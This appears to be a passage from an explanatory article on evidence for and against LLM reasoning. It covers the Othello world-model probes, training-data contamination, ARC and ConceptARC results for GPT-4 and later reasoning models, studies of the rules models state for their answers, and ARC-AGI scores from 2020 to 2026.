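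Later work confirmed the main finding and corrected a detail. Li's team had thought that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form, because linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same model and found a linear form. The model recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, while the earlier probes had tested for black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found that several other language models also learned the layout of the board.

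### Contamination in 2026

Li's team could rule out memorised games because it controlled the training data. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial LLM, but they can test the model on unsolved problems, whose solutions can't be in the training data because nobody has found them. By 2026, AI models had proved previously open mathematical results.

The data contained many proofs of other results, and a sceptic can argue that the models recombined familiar techniques. Mathematicians also prove many of their theorems this way, and it is very different from looking up an answer. But these models were much stronger than GPT-4, so their proofs don't show how GPT-4 got its marks in 2023. They also don't resolve Lake's doubt about whether LLMs understand words as people do.

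Contamination has remained a problem for measuring progress, and by 2026 it had contributed to the retirement of some standard benchmarks. Mitchell's warning about public tests has therefore held up well. Bowman's view that memorisation could not explain all of the models' abilities has also held up well.

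## Visual puzzles as evidence against reasoning

### How an ARC puzzle works

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and kept 200 of its 1,000 puzzles secret so that nobody could train a program on them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with a hidden rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The answer counts only if every square is right.

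People see the grids as pictures. Researchers usually give them to an LLM as rows of numbers, where each number stands for a colour. The row 2 1 0 1, for example, means red, blue, black, blue. GPT-4 received its puzzles in this form in 2023. Here is a small invented puzzle written the same way:

```
Example 1        Example 2        New grid

3 3 3            0 1 0            0 8 0
3 7 3  →  7      0 4 0  →  4      0 2 0  →  ?
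3 3 3            0 6 0            0 5 0
```

The rule is to give the colour of the middle square, so the answer is 2.

Chollet told Biever that ARC tests "your ability to adapt to things you have not seen before", which he considers the essence of intelligence. He sees skill at a familiar task as weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or by writing the necessary knowledge into the program. A chess program can beat every human player but do nothing else. Chollet therefore wanted puzzles that were new to the solver. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or learn very early, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and simple geometry.

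### The 2020 contest and the human score

Chollet organised an ARC contest for programs in 2020, on the data-science website Kaggle. The winning program solved 21% of 100 secret puzzles, with three guesses at each. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) explains that the program searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, such as rotating the grid, until it found one that fitted the examples. Its developer did not think the method brought artificial general intelligence any closer.

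Biever compares the 21% with a score of 80% for people. The 80% figure comes from a 2021 study in which 95 people each tried 10 puzzles from a set of 40, though Moskvichev and colleagues give the result as about 84%. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later study found a much lower average of 64% on ARC's public evaluation puzzles. Neither study used the secret puzzles that the programs had to solve. People were far ahead in 2020 by either figure, but a later program that scored 70% would be below the human average in the first study and above it in the second.

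### ConceptARC

Mitchell's team saw two problems with ARC. Many of its puzzles are hard even for people, so a program could improve without its score rising. And a program that solves one counting puzzle may have found a trick that works only on that puzzle. The team therefore wrote ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles on 16 concepts, with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle.

The puzzles for a concept differ in everything except the concept. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape, and in another, only the lines that point in the same direction. In a third, the solver sees a grid split into two halves and copies both if they match, but only the left one if they don't. A trick that works on one puzzle is unlikely to work on the others.

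Moskvichev and colleagues tested GPT-4, the two best programs from the 2020 contest and 415 people recruited online. All had three guesses at each test grid.

| Solver | Average over the 16 concepts | Best concept | Worst concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 97% | 83% |
| 2020 contest winner | 51% | 77% | 23% |
| 2020 runner-up | 28% | 57% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 33% | 3% |

The scores in Biever's feature agree with those in the paper. GPT-4 scored 33% on one concept and less than 30% on the other 15, and the contest winner scored below 60% on 11 of the 16.

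The researchers left out 67 people who had failed very simple puzzles or given nonsensical explanations, which was reasonable but probably raised people's average score of 91%. Having three guesses also helped people, whose score fell to 73% when Mitchell's team later counted only first guesses. GPT-4 may have gained less from its extra guesses, because the researchers had set its temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 72 points.

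People and GPT-4 also made different kinds of mistakes. Many of people's mistakes were near misses, such as a grid one row too large, or a copied object in the right place with the original missing. GPT-4's mistakes were harder to interpret. It always answered in the right format, so formatting did not cause its low score.

### Was the test fair to GPT-4?

Bowman told Biever that ConceptARC was skewed against GPT-4, partly because it is a visual test. Even if LLMs were very good at this kind of reasoning, he said, "I don't think you'd really expect this experiment to have worked". In the invented puzzle above, for example, the 8, 2 and 5 form an obvious vertical line when shown as a picture, but in text zeros separate them, and a model has to work out that they are in the same column.

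Mitchell partly accepted this, saying it might not be "a totally fair comparison", since people have a highly developed visual system and GPT-4 had only language. But the contest programs also received the puzzles as numbers, and the better one scored 51%, so the numbers contained enough information to solve many of the puzzles. Unlike GPT-4, however, those programs had built-in operations for handling grids.

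Sam Acquaviva, a computational cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered Bowman with 1D-ARC, another team's benchmark in which each pattern is confined to a single row, so the model has no columns to reconstruct. GPT-4 did better on it, but Acquaviva thought the gain was too small to suggest that the model was reliably finding the rules. The layout may have caused some of GPT-4's trouble with full grids, as Bowman suspected, but one-row puzzles may also simply be easier, and GPT-4 still made mistakes on them.

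### The predictions about image input

OpenAI had built a version of GPT-4 that could read images but had not yet released it to the public when Biever wrote her feature. Mitchell doubted that it would do much better on ConceptARC, and Acquaviva said he "would be shocked" if it did.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, November 2023) reported that GPT-4V, which can read images, did substantially worse on pictures of the simplest puzzles than the text-only GPT-4 did on numerical versions. The study also gave the text-only model fuller instructions and a worked example, and concluded that neither model could reliably form abstractions at a human level.

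Mitchell explained her prediction by saying that LLMs lacked people's abstract concepts. The result fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the model could not read the grids properly. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what rule a model used to produce its answer.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Beger and colleagues, who include Mitchell, tested three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model to complete a grid and describe the rule. In some tests, the models could also write and run Python programs. The table shows how often the first guess was right, with the models set to medium reasoning effort.

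| Solver | Numbers | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 4% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 5% | 7% |
| People | not tested | 73% | not tested |

When given the puzzles as numbers, the format in which GPT-4 had failed, o3 did slightly better than people who saw them as pictures. All three models did very badly when given pictures, so Mitchell and Acquaviva's prediction held for them too. With text input, however, the best model had caught up with people in about two years.

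The researchers then read the rules. When the models worked from numbers and could use Python, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was wrong or fitted the examples in a way the puzzle's designers had not intended. The figure was about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify about a fifth of the rules people gave.

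One ConceptARC puzzle has the same rule as the invented puzzle above, which is to give the middle colour. Claude's rule was instead to find the least common numbers and choose the second smallest of them, or the only one if there was just one. This happened to produce the right answer in the researchers' puzzle. It also fits both examples in the invented puzzle, but it gives 5 for the new grid instead of 2. Claude's rule also depends on the order of the numbers, which are only labels for colours, and a person looking at a picture would have no reason to think that red is smaller than green.

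When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the models were better at finding the rules than at drawing the grids. When it could use Python, o3 described the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but completed only 29% of the grids correctly. For Gemini the figures were 24% and 6%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, which suggests that poor vision caused many of the failures. This supports Bowman's complaint that a low score on a visual test can hide some ability to reason. It supports his view of GPT-4 less strongly, because GPT-4 was a much earlier model.

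A model's description of its rule might not match how it reached the answer. Beger and colleagues compared the rules with the grids, and the two agreed in over 90% of the cases they examined. That makes the descriptions useful evidence, though a model could still reach a grid one way and describe another. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because nobody has given people the puzzles as numbers. People might look for patterns in the numbers too if they had nothing else to look at.

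### More puzzles for each concept

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles on the same 16 concepts, and used it to make 1,600 new ones with ten test grids each. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new set. Training on the original puzzles could explain part of the drop, but some of the new puzzles may also be harder, such as the counting puzzles, which show the count in a less familiar way.

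The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Mondorf and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models do not apply rules consistently. Still, a solver with an independent 63% chance on each grid would get all ten right in only about 1% of puzzles. The model seems to have mastered some rules and to grasp many others only partially or unreliably. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and poorly on counting (33%) and on judging whether things are the same (36%).

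The researchers also found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activity inside the models even when the puzzles looked different. This suggests that the models represent something more general than the individual puzzle. But the researchers did not change that activity to see whether the answers changed, as Li's team had done with Othello, so it is unclear whether the models use it to solve the puzzles.

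### ARC scores from 2020 to 2026

Chollet's original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, stayed difficult for AI longer than most benchmarks. By April 2023 the best result on the secret puzzles was still 31%, from a combination of the top two programs of 2020. A new contest in 2024 offered $600,000 for a score above 85%. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest, according to ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that runs it, so nobody won the money.

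Soon afterwards, Chollet and his colleagues tested an early version of o3 on a different unpublished set of 100 puzzles. It scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort, and Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough". The high-effort score is above both human averages, though people had attempted different puzzles. LLMs that are not reasoning models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. On this test, the extra work before answering mattered more than model size, to which Bowman had linked progress.

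ARC Prize has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same kind of grid puzzle. People without training can solve all of its puzzles, though the average person would not necessarily get 100%. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it.

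| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | 21% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Early version of o3, high effort | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
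| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with provider adapter | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard set-up | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, with provider adapter | 100% |

The 24% score on ARC-AGI-2 cost $0.20 per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). A year later, four teams passed 85% on the secret puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Contest programs have to run offline on limited hardware, so these teams could not send the puzzles to the largest commercial models.

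*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard by running an open LLM on four graphics processors for twelve hours. Several copies of the LLM write, test and revise small programs that transform the grids. The 2020 winner also searched for a program that fitted the examples, but it could only combine operations that a person had written in advance.

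Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% in the spring of 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the benchmark, but only in the "provider adapter" set-up. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar changes helped its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

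This is a new form of the dispute between Bowman and Mitchell about fairness. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies' models, because it treats them all alike. The adapter is probably better for comparing a model with a person, since people remember what they worked out on their last move. The adapter also makes a large difference to scores. According to Faisal, in December 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% without it.

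People can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so ARC Prize also counts how many moves a player needs. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The whole test cost about $26,000 in the standard set-up and $19,000 with the adapter, where the model scored 99.9%. The standard test cost less when the model reasoned more. At medium effort, the model scored only 38.6% and the test cost $48,000, because the model took more moves to solve the games.

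ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking its position and planning moves. This is much closer to what Chollet wanted to test than Claude's rule about the second-smallest number. But it is an observation about one model, not a systematic check like the one Mitchell's team made on ConceptARC. In preliminary experiments, that team also found signs that models had adapted too closely to the usual number format on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so high scores on those versions may overstate how well the models would do on the same puzzles in another format.

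ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to release in early 2027. Its tasks are meant to require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.
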